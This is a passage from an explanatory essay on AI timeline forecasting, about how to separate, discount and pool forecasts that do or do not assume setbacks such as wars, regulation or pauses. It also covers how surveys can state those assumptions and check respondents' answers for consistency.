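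Running the full risk model a second time, with another 30% chance of a further five-year delay, gives nearly the same median and distorts the rest of the distribution. In the table, 2034.5 means the middle of 2034.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No setbacks | 2028.2 | 2033.0 | 2037.8 |
| Risk model applied once | 2028.7 | 2034.5 | 2040.0 |
| Risk model applied twice | 2029.4 | 2035.9 | 2042.5 |

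Even when setbacks should be added, moving every date by the average delay is wrong. In the example, applying the risk model once moves the 10% date by about half a year and the 90% date by more than two years. The median moves by exactly the average delay only because the original distribution is flat and the delay is short.

When the possible delay is long, the average delay can be very different from the shift in the median. If the 30% risk were of a 50-year delay, the average delay would be 15 years, but the median would move only to the middle of 2035. Adding 15 years to the original median would give 2048, even though the setback was counted only once.

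### Forecasts that include some of the delay

Many forecasts fall between the two extremes, such as a model that slows the growth of compute but ignores war. The inclusion share, λ, measures how much of the full discount is already there. From its definition, the published probability f is

f = N × (1 − λ(1 − k)).

The correct unconditional probability is still kN, so dividing kN by f gives the multiplier that remains to be applied:

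k / (1 − λ(1 − k)).

For k = 0.8 and a no-setback probability of 60%, this works out as follows.

| Share already included (λ) | Published forecast | Remaining multiplier | Correct result | Result of applying 0.8 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.80 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.89 | 48% | 43.2% |
| 1 | 48% | 1 | 48% | 38.4% |

At λ = 0.5, the remaining multiplier is 0.89 rather than 0.9, because it applies to a number that is already smaller than 60%.

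The formula works best when λ represents identifiable risks. Suppose the possibility of war lowers the forecast from 60% to 54%, and the possibility of a pause lowers it further to 48%. A forecast that includes war but not pauses has a λ of 0.5, and an analyst who knows this can add a risk model for pauses alone. Adding a general model of "geopolitical and regulatory risk" would count the risk of war twice.

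A guessed λ is much less useful. If a published forecast is 48% and the reader knows nothing about its assumptions, the unconditional probability could be 48% (λ = 1), about 43% (λ = 0.5) or 38.4% (λ = 0). λ can also change with the date. A model that slows compute growth from 2029 includes no delay for a 2028 deadline but may include a good deal for 2040.

### The opposite error

People can also leave a delay out entirely, by reading a no-setback forecast as a prediction of what will happen. In the running example they would use 60% instead of the correct 48%, and in the date example they would plan for the start of 2033 instead of the middle of 2034.

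Some of the best-known forecasts are easy to mistake for overall best guesses. Lifland's median of January 2030 for the Automated Coder, for example, assumes the fastest technically feasible progress. A government that uses that date as its own best guess has made no allowance for wars, regulations or pauses. If regulation then delayed AI by several years, the government's plan would be wrong, but Lifland's forecast might not be, because it assumed no such delay.

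For a reader who has only the published number, neither error is safer than the other. Take a published forecast of 48% and a k of 0.8. If the forecast already includes setbacks, discounting it gives a figure 9.6 points too low. If it doesn't, leaving it alone gives a figure 9.6 points too high. Discounting to be cautious is therefore not a good rule, and the cautious direction depends on the reader. Someone preparing for dangerous AI would rather avoid a figure that is too low, while an investor who needs revenue by 2035 would rather avoid one that is too high.

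The two errors can also make analysts appear to disagree when they started from the same forecaster's beliefs. An analyst who reads the 60% as unconditional will report 60%, while one who discounts the 48% again will report 38.4%.

### Ten probabilities that multiply to 0.4%

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put setbacks into their forecast as separate steps, so readers can see exactly where the discount belongs. They listed ten things that have to go right for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones succeeding.

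| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
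| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five steps are technical and industrial, and they multiply to about 1.1%. The five derailment steps multiply to about 0.38.

Multiplying by 0.38 is legitimate only if the 1.1% excludes derailments, which the paper doesn't make fully clear. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the earlier steps were meant to give the probability of developing AGI "given that nothing weird happens in the world". Ted Sanders replied "Bingo" and explained that he thought it was easier to forecast derailments separately than to mix them invisibly into the other steps.

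The 1.1% is therefore a no-setback forecast, and the 0.4% is an unconditional one that counts each derailment once. Applying the 0.38 again to the 0.4% would give 0.15%, but few people would make such an obvious mistake. A more tempting mistake is to apply the 0.38 to someone else's forecast. The median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply roughly a 27% chance of AGI by 2043, if one interpolates linearly between their published dates. Multiplying that by 0.38 gives about 10%, but the experts' question did not exclude wars or regulations, so the 27% is already unconditional in form.

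Forecasters shouldn't use the 0.38 even if their forecast excludes setbacks, because the figure depends on how late Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the milestone. Sanders explains in the forum discussion that they expect it near the end of the period, if it comes by 2043 at all, and that this raises their odds of a derailment. A delay of two or three years could be enough to miss the deadline. If AI would otherwise reach the milestone in 2032, a war would have to delay it by more than a decade to miss it.

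The 0.38 also applies only to 2043. The paper gives a 41% chance of reaching the milestone by 2100, when far more of the delayed scenarios would have had time to reach it. Multiplying the 41% by 0.38 would count the same delays twice and apply a 2043 discount to a 2100 forecast.

The chain itself may contain a little double counting. Sanders defends the technical estimates partly by pointing to the slow progress of self-driving cars. He means that learning from the real world takes time, but regulation slowed self-driving cars too. If evidence like this lowered the technical estimates, they already include some delay from regulation. The effect is small, because even if half of the full discount were already in the 1.1%, the remaining multiplier would be about 0.55, and the final answer would be 0.6% instead of 0.4%. Removing the derailment steps altogether would only raise it to 1.1%, so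 people who think the forecast is far too low must disagree mainly with the first five steps.

### What the critics said about the derailment steps

Christiano was unsure what the derailment probabilities measured. He argued that a war between China and Taiwan makes AGI harder to build but not impossible, so it was wrong to multiply the probabilities as though every bad event had to be avoided. Sanders answered that the 70% was the chance that war wouldn't delay the milestone beyond 2043, not the chance of avoiding war, and he thought most wars wouldn't delay it that long.

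Christiano then suggested that the 0.7 was basically a ratio between the probabilities of AGI before and after thinking explicitly about war. (He inverted the ratio, since a factor below 1 needs the later probability as the numerator.) This factor discounts for war alone, so it can be combined with any forecast, provided the forecaster had not yet thought about war.

Sanders's answer deals with each setback separately, but small setbacks can add up. If AI is on course to reach the milestone three years before the deadline, a war or a depression that delays it by two years won't make it miss the deadline, but both together might. Christiano objected more broadly that success in one area can make up for failure in another. He compared the method to estimating the chance that a sum of five normally distributed numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives about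 3% instead of 50%. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could compensate for a loss of chips, so the effect of a war depends on how well the research has gone.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, argued that the paper's estimates did not properly reflect its own conditions. The war step assumes that the world has already massively expanded chip production, and Ngo argued that Taiwan would matter far less in such a world than it does now. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that the war estimate might be too high because it was based on where factories are today. If the risk of derailment by war were 15% instead of 30%, the final estimate would rise from 0.40% to 0.49%.

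But making more chips doesn't necessarily reduce dependence on Taiwan. Elsewhere in the discussion, Sanders said that if TSMC's factories were lost, Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, would have to win capacity at Samsung, adapt its designs to Samsung's process, and wait for new factories. He thought this would cause a delay of a few years. He added that in a boom, Nvidia might already be using most of the capacity at both companies and have nowhere to move its production. Ngo's point therefore depends on the expansion creating spare capacity outside Taiwan.

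Ngo made a similar argument about regulation. Heavy regulation would slow both algorithms and hardware, so if the technical steps have all succeeded, heavy regulation probably didn't happen. Suppose there is a 30% chance of heavy regulation, and the technical steps succeed half the time without it but only a tenth of the time with it. The chance that the steps succeed is then

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%,

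and only 3 of those 38 points come from worlds with heavy regulation. Among the worlds where the steps succeed, the chance of heavy regulation falls from 30% to about 8%. On this reading, the technical probabilities already include the effect of regulation, and a 30% discount afterwards would count most of it again.

Whether the objection works depends on what "conditional on the earlier steps" means. Sanders eventually clarified that the technical steps needn't have happened yet. The derailment steps apply to a world that *would* reach the milestone if nothing derailed it. Knowing that a world would succeed without regulation gives no evidence about whether it is regulated, so in the example the chance of heavy regulation stays at 30%. After this exchange Ngo said he didn't necessarily disagree with the paper's 70% for regulation, though he would usually leave regulation out of a forecast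 because he wants to tell people what happens if nobody acts.

The clarification also answered an objection about timing. Ngo had argued that if the technical steps have only about a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, any success would probably come just before the deadline, leaving hardly any time afterward for the 62% risk of derailment. But derailments can happen at any point along the way. A pandemic in 2025 would count if it delayed a milestone from 2042 to 2045.

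Finally, Ngo proposed adding "rerailments", extreme events that put AI back on track when it would otherwise have been late. An international race to AGI or a surge of investment during an economic boom might do this. He gave three such events a 5% chance each and got about a 14% chance of reaching the milestone by 2043, over thirty times the paper's estimate. He noted that even at 1% each, the answer would be around 3%. Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't explicitly assigned any probability to these scenarios and that doing so was "very reasonable".

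Ngo's sum seems to make the opposite mistake about setbacks, because it counts every rerailed world as reaching the milestone. If those worlds are merely on track, by his definition, they can be derailed like any others. The paper's 38% chance of avoiding derailment would then lower the total from 14% to about 6%, which is still many times 0.4%. Adding a risk model that contains only bad surprises makes a forecast too late if the original forecast also left out good surprises.

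### When fast progress causes the setback

The calculations so far have used a fixed chance of a setback, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make it depend on whether the world is on track for transformative AGI. If it is, they assume more war and regulation, a higher risk of engineered pandemics, and a lower risk of disruption by natural ones.

This dependence makes the phrase "no-setback probability" ambiguous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is on track to reach a milestone by some deadline. An on-track world has a 40% chance of a setback, any other world has a 10% chance, and a setback always means missing the deadline. The unconditional probability of arrival is

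0.5 × 60% = 30%.

If somebody could prevent all setbacks, the probability would be 50%. But if we only learn that no setback happened, it is 40%. Setbacks are rarer in worlds where AI is progressing slowly, so their absence is some evidence of slow progress. (In numbers, 75% of all worlds avoid a setback, and 30 divided by 75 is 40%.)

| Meaning of "no setback" | Probability of arrival | Correct discount factor |
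|---|---|---|
| Somebody prevents all setbacks | 50% | 0.60 |
| No setback happens to occur | 40% | 0.75 |

Both rows give 30%. Multiplying the 50% by the 0.75 instead gives 37.5%, which leaves out some of the delay. Multiplying the 40% by the 0.60 gives 24%, which counts some of it twice. The paper's 0.38 is a discount of the first kind, so it fits the 1.1% chance of being on track, but it would be too severe for a probability that assumes only that no setback happens to occur.

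A short timeline leaves less time for setbacks, but reactions to fast progress can offset some of that advantage. If the risk of a setback is 3% a year, the total risk is about 14% for a milestone five years away and about 46% for one twenty years away. If the race to reach the nearer milestone raises the annual risk to 8%, its total risk becomes 34%. That is still lower than the risk for the distant milestone, but a bigger reaction from governments could make it higher.

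A forecaster who understands this may barely change an unconditional forecast after impressive news. In the running example, suppose new results raise the no-setback chance of arrival by 2035 from 60% to 70%, but also alarm governments, which raises the chance of a setback from 30% to 45%. If a setback still cuts the chance of arrival to a third, k falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and the unconditional probability rises only from 48% to 49%. An analyst who kept k at 0.8 would publish 56%.

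The forecast rose by only one point, from 48% to 49%, because the forecaster had already allowed for a regulatory backlash to the news. Somebody who saw only those two numbers might think the forecaster had ignored the news or overlooked how governments would react to it. Discounting the 49% for a backlash would lower it to about 34% and count the same backlash twice.

Some setbacks could speed up AI. Erich Grunewald, another participant in the discussion of the paper, thought there was maybe a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, for instance if it led governments to spend much more on AI. He thought this was more plausible for a war that began by about 2030 than for one in 2041, which would leave almost no time for the extra spending to matter. A risk model that gives every war a positive delay leaves out this possibility, so it would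 overstate the average delay even when added to a forecast that doesn't account for war.

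## How can a forecast question make its assumptions about setbacks explicit?

A forecast question can make its assumptions explicit by listing the setbacks it covers, with a threshold and a date for each, and by asking for the chance that AI arrives both with and without them. The laws of probability connect these answers, so researchers can check whether a respondent's forecasts are consistent. Asking this way takes longer than asking for a single year, and some problems remain, such as how to score a forecast that assumes a war that never happens.

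### Replacing "major negative disruption"

The AI Impacts survey's phrase "major negative disruption" leaves respondents to decide whether a recession, a ban on chip exports or a six-month pause in AI training counts. If they decide differently, their forecasts rest on different assumptions, and the median of their answers has no clear meaning.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had to make vague terms specific when they turned interviews with AI experts into forecasting questions. They give the example of "major progress in interpretability by 2030", meaning progress in understanding how AI models work inside. Nobody can settle that question until someone defines "major". For another question, about AI systems taking power away from people, they listed measurable events, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more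 than a year.

Setbacks need the same treatment. The thresholds below are only illustrations, and a survey could reasonably choose others.

| Vague term | Possible replacement |
|---|---|
| Recession | World GDP falls by at least 3% in a calendar year, according to the IMF |
| Chip shortage | World shipments of advanced AI chips over six months are at least 40% lower than a year earlier |
| Pause | A law, treaty or public agreement stops three of the five companies with the most computing power from starting larger training runs for six months |
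| War | Fighting between China and Taiwan or the United States kills at least 1,000 people within 12 months |
| Pandemic | A new disease kills at least 5 million people within 12 months, according to the World Health Organization |

Each event also needs dates, such as a start between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2035. Respondents can still disagree about how likely a six-month pause is, but they will know that a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August 2026 wouldn't count.

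A precise threshold can still be a poor measure of severity. At a 2023 workshop on AI policy, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that leads a senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to make a public statement of concern. This is easy to check, but officials might make such a statement about a minor incident or fail to make one about a serious incident.

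McCaslin and colleagues' question writers looked for mistakes of this kind by imagining cases where a question would wrongly resolve as yes or no. Recent events are a good source of such cases. For example, a question about restrictions on release could add "or withdraws access to a released system" to cover orders like the US government's suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

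The list of setbacks also has to be complete enough for its purpose. A "no-setback" forecast still includes the risk of any setback not on the list, such as a solar storm, so the instructions should tell respondents to allow for unlisted events as they normally would.

### Four questions about one milestone

With the milestone and the list in place, a survey could ask:

1. What is the chance that AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2035?
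2. What is the chance that at least one listed setback begins before the end of 2035 and before AI reaches the milestone?
3. If no listed setback begins in that period, what is the chance that AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2035?
4. If at least one does, what is the chance that AI reaches it by then?

It is best to ask for the unconditional chance before showing the list. That answer then reflects whatever the respondent considers without prompting.

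A setback that begins after AI reaches the milestone doesn't count, so if AI gets there in 2033 and a war starts in 2034, this outcome belongs with the no-setback worlds. A war that starts in 2032 does count, even if AI reaches the milestone while the fighting is still going on. (The running example used a simpler rule and counted every setback before the end of 2035. The formula works with either rule, as long as all the questions use the same one.)

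### Checking the answers against each other

Suppose a respondent answers 55%, 30%, 60% and 20%. Her last three answers imply an unconditional chance of

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%,

which is 7 points below the 55% she gave. Rounding can't explain the gap. Even if she rounded every answer to the nearest 5%, the highest chance her last three answers could imply is 51.5%, and her first answer must have been at least 52.5%.

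The survey should show her the gap and ask which answer she wants to change. Changing any one of them would close it.

| Answer she changes | From | To | What the change would mean | Discount factor (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional chance | 55% | 48% | Her first answer left out some of the delay | 0.80 |
| Chance of a setback | 30% | 12.5% | She had overestimated the risk | 0.92 |
| Chance without a setback | 60% | 70% | She is more optimistic about the technology | 0.79 |
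| Chance with a setback | 20% | 43% | She thinks AI development would cope better | 0.92 |

The arithmetic doesn't show which correction is right. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasts by language models, has a similar example in which a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one of these must be wrong, and the paper argues that the evidence and reasoning behind each number should guide the correction. A survey can apply this to people by asking for their reasons before they revise their forecasts.

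If she keeps her last three answers and lowers the first from 55% to 48%, the survey has measured her inclusion share, λ. Her revised answer is 12 points below her no-setback forecast of 60%, but her original answer was only 5 points below it, so λ was 5/12, or about 0.42. Collecting these answers from a whole panel would show how much of the delay people include when nobody reminds them.

Weaker checks would miss her mistake. McCaslin and colleagues asked for the chance of an event, the chance of the final outcome, and the chance of that outcome if the event happens. They then checked that the outcome wasn't less likely than the outcome and the event together. She would pass easily, because her 55% for the outcome only has to be at least 0.3 × 20% = 6%. They would then have calculated from her other answers that her chance without a setback was 70%, although she would have said 60% if asked.

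People need a check like this. *Conditional Trees* reports that forecasters often gave incoherent answers at first, even though most were superforecasters. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), 96 people estimated how likely a decision-maker was to act, how likely she would think she was to succeed, and the lowest chance of success at which she would act. Many put her perceived chance of success above that minimum but still weren't sure she would act. Working through more of these component questions improved consistency only slightly, which is a reason to point out inconsistencies to respondents instead of hoping they will notice them.

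Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) have come closest to testing the whole procedure, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast quantities such as US economic growth, first unconditionally and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Respondents also gave the probability of each scenario. The researchers invited experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent to revise them, but made clear that they could keep any answers they meant.

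The revisions had little effect on the group results. Economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3% a year, and their unconditional forecast stayed at 2.5%. The researchers then excluded people whose unconditional forecast was still outside the range of their three conditional ones. This reduced the growth sample from 69 to 64 economists and from 401 to 261 members of the public. The researchers had not invited the public to revise their forecasts, so the difference doesn't show that economists think more consistently.

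These results come from a loose check, and a stricter one might have more effect. By the formula in the paper, Karger and colleagues flagged an unconditional forecast only when it differed from the implied one by more than five times its own size. The respondent above would pass that test, and 55% also lies between 20% and 60%, so they would have kept her answers. A loose test made some sense for growth forecasts, because a weighted average of medians isn't exactly the overall median. For probabilities the weighted average is exact, so researchers can question any gap too large to come from rounding.

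Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Someone who answers 48%, 30%, 60% and 20% passes perfectly, and all four numbers could still be badly wrong.

### Existing methods

Conditional trees are most useful for deciding which setbacks to list. These diagrams show events that might happen and how much each would raise or lower the chance of some final outcome. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight forecasters then judged a selection. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites.

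"Informative" here means that an event is reasonably likely and that learning whether it happened would change the forecast. The same test can help choose which setbacks to list. A war that has a 10% chance of happening and would lower the chance of arrival by 40 points lowers it by 4 points on average. A pause that has a 50% chance and would lower it by 2 points lowers it by only 1 on average, so the war is more worth listing. However, the interviewers looked for events that were at least 10% likely, and a timeline survey that copied this rule might leave out rarer disasters that matter a lot.

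The trial was small and tested how informative the questions were, without checking the accuracy of the forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and that there is little experimental evidence on the best way to ask for them.

Metaculus offers paired conditional questions, in which users forecast an outcome once assuming that some event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. The 2023 workshop used a similar design to study policies. On one question about hardware policies, forecasters put the chance that more than ten groups would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% under one assumption and 68% under the other. Only five or six people answered the average question, and Metaculus warned against treating the numbers as authoritative.

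A pair of forecasts like this doesn't give the unconditional chance, so readers also need the probability of the event.

SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework) and IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) are protocols for running sessions with experts. In both, the experts make private estimates and then discuss them. A SHELF group works with a facilitator to agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. In IDEA, the experts revise their estimates privately and the organizers combine them. Either protocol could use the four questions, and experts might discover during the discussion that one of them had counted a chip shortage and another hadn't.

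### Problems that careful wording doesn't solve

Listing setbacks can make them seem more likely, just as splitting one cause of car trouble into two branches gave it more weight in the fault-tree experiment. A survey could measure this effect by asking all respondents for the chance of at least one setback, but first asking half of them for the chance of each setback separately. The answers can also be checked for consistency. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes the rule that if one event implies another, the implied event must be at least as likely. So the chance of at least one setback can't be lower than the chance of any single setback on the list, such as a war. It also can't be higher than the sum of the separate chances.

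A harder problem is that "given a war" differs from "if someone caused a war", since wars may be more likely when AI is advancing quickly. McCaslin and colleagues allowed for this by not requiring the links in their trees to be causal. A Forecasting Research Institute result is easy to misread for the same reason. The median expert gave a 10% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Speeding up AI wouldn't necessarily multiply the risk by five, because worlds with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition or weaker regulation.

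The rule about setbacks after arrival creates another difference of this kind. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of reaching a milestone in 2028 and otherwise won't reach it until after 2035. There is also a 40% chance of a war in 2032, which would have no effect on AI. The war counts as a setback only if AI hasn't arrived, so the chance of a setback is 50% × 40% = 20%. AI arrives by 2035 only in cases without a setback, so the chance of arrival given no setback is 50/80 = 62.5%. Comparing this with the unconditional 50% would wrongly suggest that the war delays AI.

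The remedy is to also ask, "If something made every listed setback impossible until 2036, and nothing else changed, what would the chance of arrival be?" In the example the answer is 50%, which correctly shows that the war makes no difference. The consistency check still needs the ordinary "given" answers, but this question is the one to use for measuring how much delay setbacks cause.

If no listed setback begins by 2035, nobody can score the respondent's 20%, because it was conditional on one. The usual solution is to cancel forecasts whose condition never comes true, and this doesn't reward dishonest answers. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast is scored, someone who believes 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for answering 20% and 0.17 for answering 30%. *One Probability,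 Two Roles* (2026) gives the general result that a person minimizes her expected Brier score under the condition by reporting the conditional probability she believes.

Cancelling does throw away data, however. One alternative is to ask for the probabilities of the four possible combinations. For someone whose answers are 48%, 30%, 60% and 20%, these are:

| | AI arrives by 2035 | AI doesn't arrive by 2035 |
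|---|---|---|
| No listed setback first | 42% | 28% |
| At least one listed setback first | 6% | 24% |

Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so researchers can always score the set. They can also recover the conditional forecast by division (6/30 = 20%). Shorter-term questions about less serious setbacks, such as whether a company will release a model on time if regulators open an investigation, would build a track record sooner.

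McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying people again once it is known whether the events in their trees happened. If a war began in 2028, researchers could ask the respondent for a new forecast and see whether it had fallen to about 20%. This would test whether she can predict her own reaction to a setback, but not whether that reaction is right.

Long surveys also tire people. Karger and colleagues' survey covered far more than four questions and took eight hours on average. They paid experts $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 they contacted completed it. Few people will do that much work for a timeline forecast, though the length may be only one reason for the low response.

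If a survey asks about every combination of setbacks, each added setback doubles the number of questions. McCaslin and colleagues asked about all 16 combinations of four events, and gave the task only to superforecasters because it was demanding. The four-question set avoids this growth by treating the whole list as one condition, but the answers then don't show which setback matters most. A large survey could find out by giving each respondent one randomly chosen setback to consider separately. McCaslin and colleagues spread the work in a similar way, giving each expert three or six of their 13 main questions.

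### What did the panel's 23% mean?

A few words in a forecast question can change what the answers mean, as a dispute over the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel shows. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and its report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030.

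The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (LEAP is the panel's acronym), worked out how much the difference could matter. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and she expects 86% of panelists to choose it. If progress isn't rapid, she puts both figures at 20%. Her views are the same throughout the table.

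| What the survey asks for | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 23% |
| Chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice | 36% |
| Share of panelists choosing "rapid", scored by squared error | 35% |
| Share of panelists choosing "rapid", scored by absolute error | 20% |

Her best answer is the average of the shares she expects if forecasts are scored by squared error, but the median, here the 20% she thinks more likely, if they are scored by absolute error. Few respondents would work this out during a long survey. At least one superforecaster who took part later said he had misunderstood the question, so it is unclear what the average of 23% measures. It therefore shouldn't be compared with AI company leaders' predictions as if it were the experts' probability of rapid progress.

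The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It asked experts to predict the panel's votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but researchers can score the forecasts by counting votes. The team also said, fairly, that the error didn't undermine the report's main findings. titotal suggested asking directly for the chance of each scenario and adding a separate question that researchers can score. That seems best, since the direct question is the one most readers care about.

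Karger and colleagues later asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average. The answer is at least a probability, but it still combines a belief about AI with a belief about how the panel will judge it.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already included a lot of progress and that respondents had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer. But "slow" would probably be the best match if a war stopped AI progress in 2027, and also if research simply proved difficult, so the answers can't show how much weight respondents gave to either possibility.

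The scenarios also describe what AI systems can do, not whether people adopt them, and the instructions name regulation as something that could hold back adoption. Respondents should therefore ignore possible laws against using a system but account for possible laws against training one. A survey about setbacks should state this distinction, because many people will think of both kinds of law as "regulation".

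The format of an answer can also affect the forecast. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey cited by Bouchard, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other unlikely events. Questions about rare setbacks such as nuclear war could have the same problem, so it would be worth testing both formats before relying on either.

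### A short reporting template

A published forecast should state the milestone, the kind of forecast, the setbacks it excludes, and how it treats the possibility that the milestone never arrives. Respondents also need instructions for answering if they think it may never arrive. Karger and colleagues, for example, told people to enter −100% for economic growth if they thought human economic activity would have ceased. A survey that asks for a year could let people answer "never", or place some of their probability after the last date offered.

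The table fills in the template for the respondent's corrected forecasts and for the expert panel's AGI date.

| | 48% by 2035 | 60% by 2035 | Expert panel: 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A system that outperforms people at every task exists, even if its developer keeps it secret | The same | More than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists |
| Kind of forecast | Unconditional | No-setback | Arrival-conditional median |
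| Excluded setbacks | None | The five listed events, if they begin from 2027 to 2035 and before arrival | None by name, but only worlds with arrival before 2100 count |
| Non-arrival | The other 52% covers later arrival and no arrival | The other 40% covers later arrival and no arrival | Left out of the date; the experts separately gave a 20% chance of no arrival before 2100 |

If there is room for only one sentence, the respondent's no-setback forecast could read, "60% by the end of 2035, assuming no major recession, chip shortage, AI pause, war over Taiwan or pandemic, as defined in the survey."

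## How should forecasts with different assumptions be combined and used?

Anyone combining forecasts should convert them to the same assumptions about setbacks before averaging them, then discount the result once for any setbacks those assumptions leave out. Which assumptions to use depends on the decision. An investor needs a forecast of what will probably happen, including any setbacks, but a government deciding whether to pause AI needs one that doesn't already assume what it will decide.

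### Why a mixed average misleads

Suppose two experts both hold the beliefs in the running example. One reports her no-setback chance of arrival by 2035, 60%, and the other reports his unconditional chance, 48%. The average, 54%, is too low as a no-setback forecast and too high as an unconditional one. An analyst who multiplies it by the discount factor of 0.8 gets about 43%, about five points below the unconditional chance that both experts believe.

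The same problem arises with dates. The experts' medians would be 2032 and 2036, which average to 2034. If the analyst then adds this example's four-year delay from setbacks, the result is 2038, which is two years too late.

Asking more people doesn't help. If a hundred experts hold these beliefs and half report each kind of forecast, the average is still 54%. If three-quarters report the no-setback kind in the next survey, the average rises to 57%, and readers may think the experts have become more optimistic about AI even though nobody has changed their mind.

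### Converting and pooling

A safer procedure has five steps:

1. Check that the forecasts concern the same milestone and deadline.
2. Classify each one as no-setback, unconditional, arrival-conditional or unknown.
3. Convert them all to one kind.
4. Pool them, for example by taking the average or the median.
5. If the decision needs an unconditional forecast and the pooled one assumes no setbacks, apply the discount once.

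The table does this for three experts who share the beliefs in the running example. The third expert reports a chance conditional on AI arriving by 2100, which all three think is 90% likely.

| Reported chance by 2035 | Kind | Unconditional chance | No-setback chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No-setback | 60% × 0.8 = 48% | 60% |
| 48% | Unconditional | 48% | 48% / 0.8 = 60% |
| 53% | Arrival-conditional | 53% × 0.9 = 48% | 48% / 0.8 = 60% |

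After conversion the apparent disagreement is gone, and the analyst can report 48% or 60%, depending on the question.

Experts have different discount factors (k), so it is best to convert each forecast with that expert's own k before averaging. Suppose one expert gives a 60% chance without setbacks and has a k of 0.9, while another gives 20% and has a k of 0.6. Their unconditional chances are 54% and 12%, which average 33%. Multiplying their average no-setback chance (40%) by their average k (0.75) gives only 30%. This method is likely to give too low a figure in practice, because experts who expect AI sooner leave less time for a setback to interfere and so tend to have a higher k.

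### How errors in k carry through

An analyst often has to guess k because the expert never stated it. If the true value is 0.8, a wrong guess has these effects:

| k used | 60% converted to unconditional | 48% converted to no-setback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 53% |

The errors run in opposite directions. Overestimating the damage from setbacks makes an unconditional forecast too low and a no-setback forecast too high.

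Averaging reduces the error from a wrong k when some of the forecasts need no conversion. If the analyst wants an unconditional average of the 60% and the 48%, only the 60% has to change, and a k of 0.7 gives an average of 45% instead of 48%. Converting both to no-setback forecasts and then discounting their average by the same k also gives 45%, but takes more work. The error grows if the analyst converts with one k and discounts with another. For example, dividing the 48% by 0.7, averaging the result with the 60% and multiplying by 0.9 gives about 58%.

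Division can also produce impossible answers. If a forecaster gives a 90% unconditional chance and the analyst guesses that k is 0.8, dividing gives 112.5%. The forecaster's own k must be at least 0.9, because her no-setback chance can't exceed 100%. An analyst who gets a result like this should also reconsider k for the other forecasts, where the same guess may cause errors that are harder to notice.

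### When nobody knows what a forecast assumes

If a forecast's assumptions are unknown, the analyst should report the result both with the whole discount (an inclusion share, λ, of 0) and with no discount (λ = 1).

Suppose we add a third forecast of 50%, with unknown assumptions, to the 60% and the 48%. If k is 0.8, the third forecast's unconditional equivalent is between 40% and 50%, so the average of the three unconditional figures is between about 45% and 49%. If k could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9, the average could be anywhere from about 42% to 51%.

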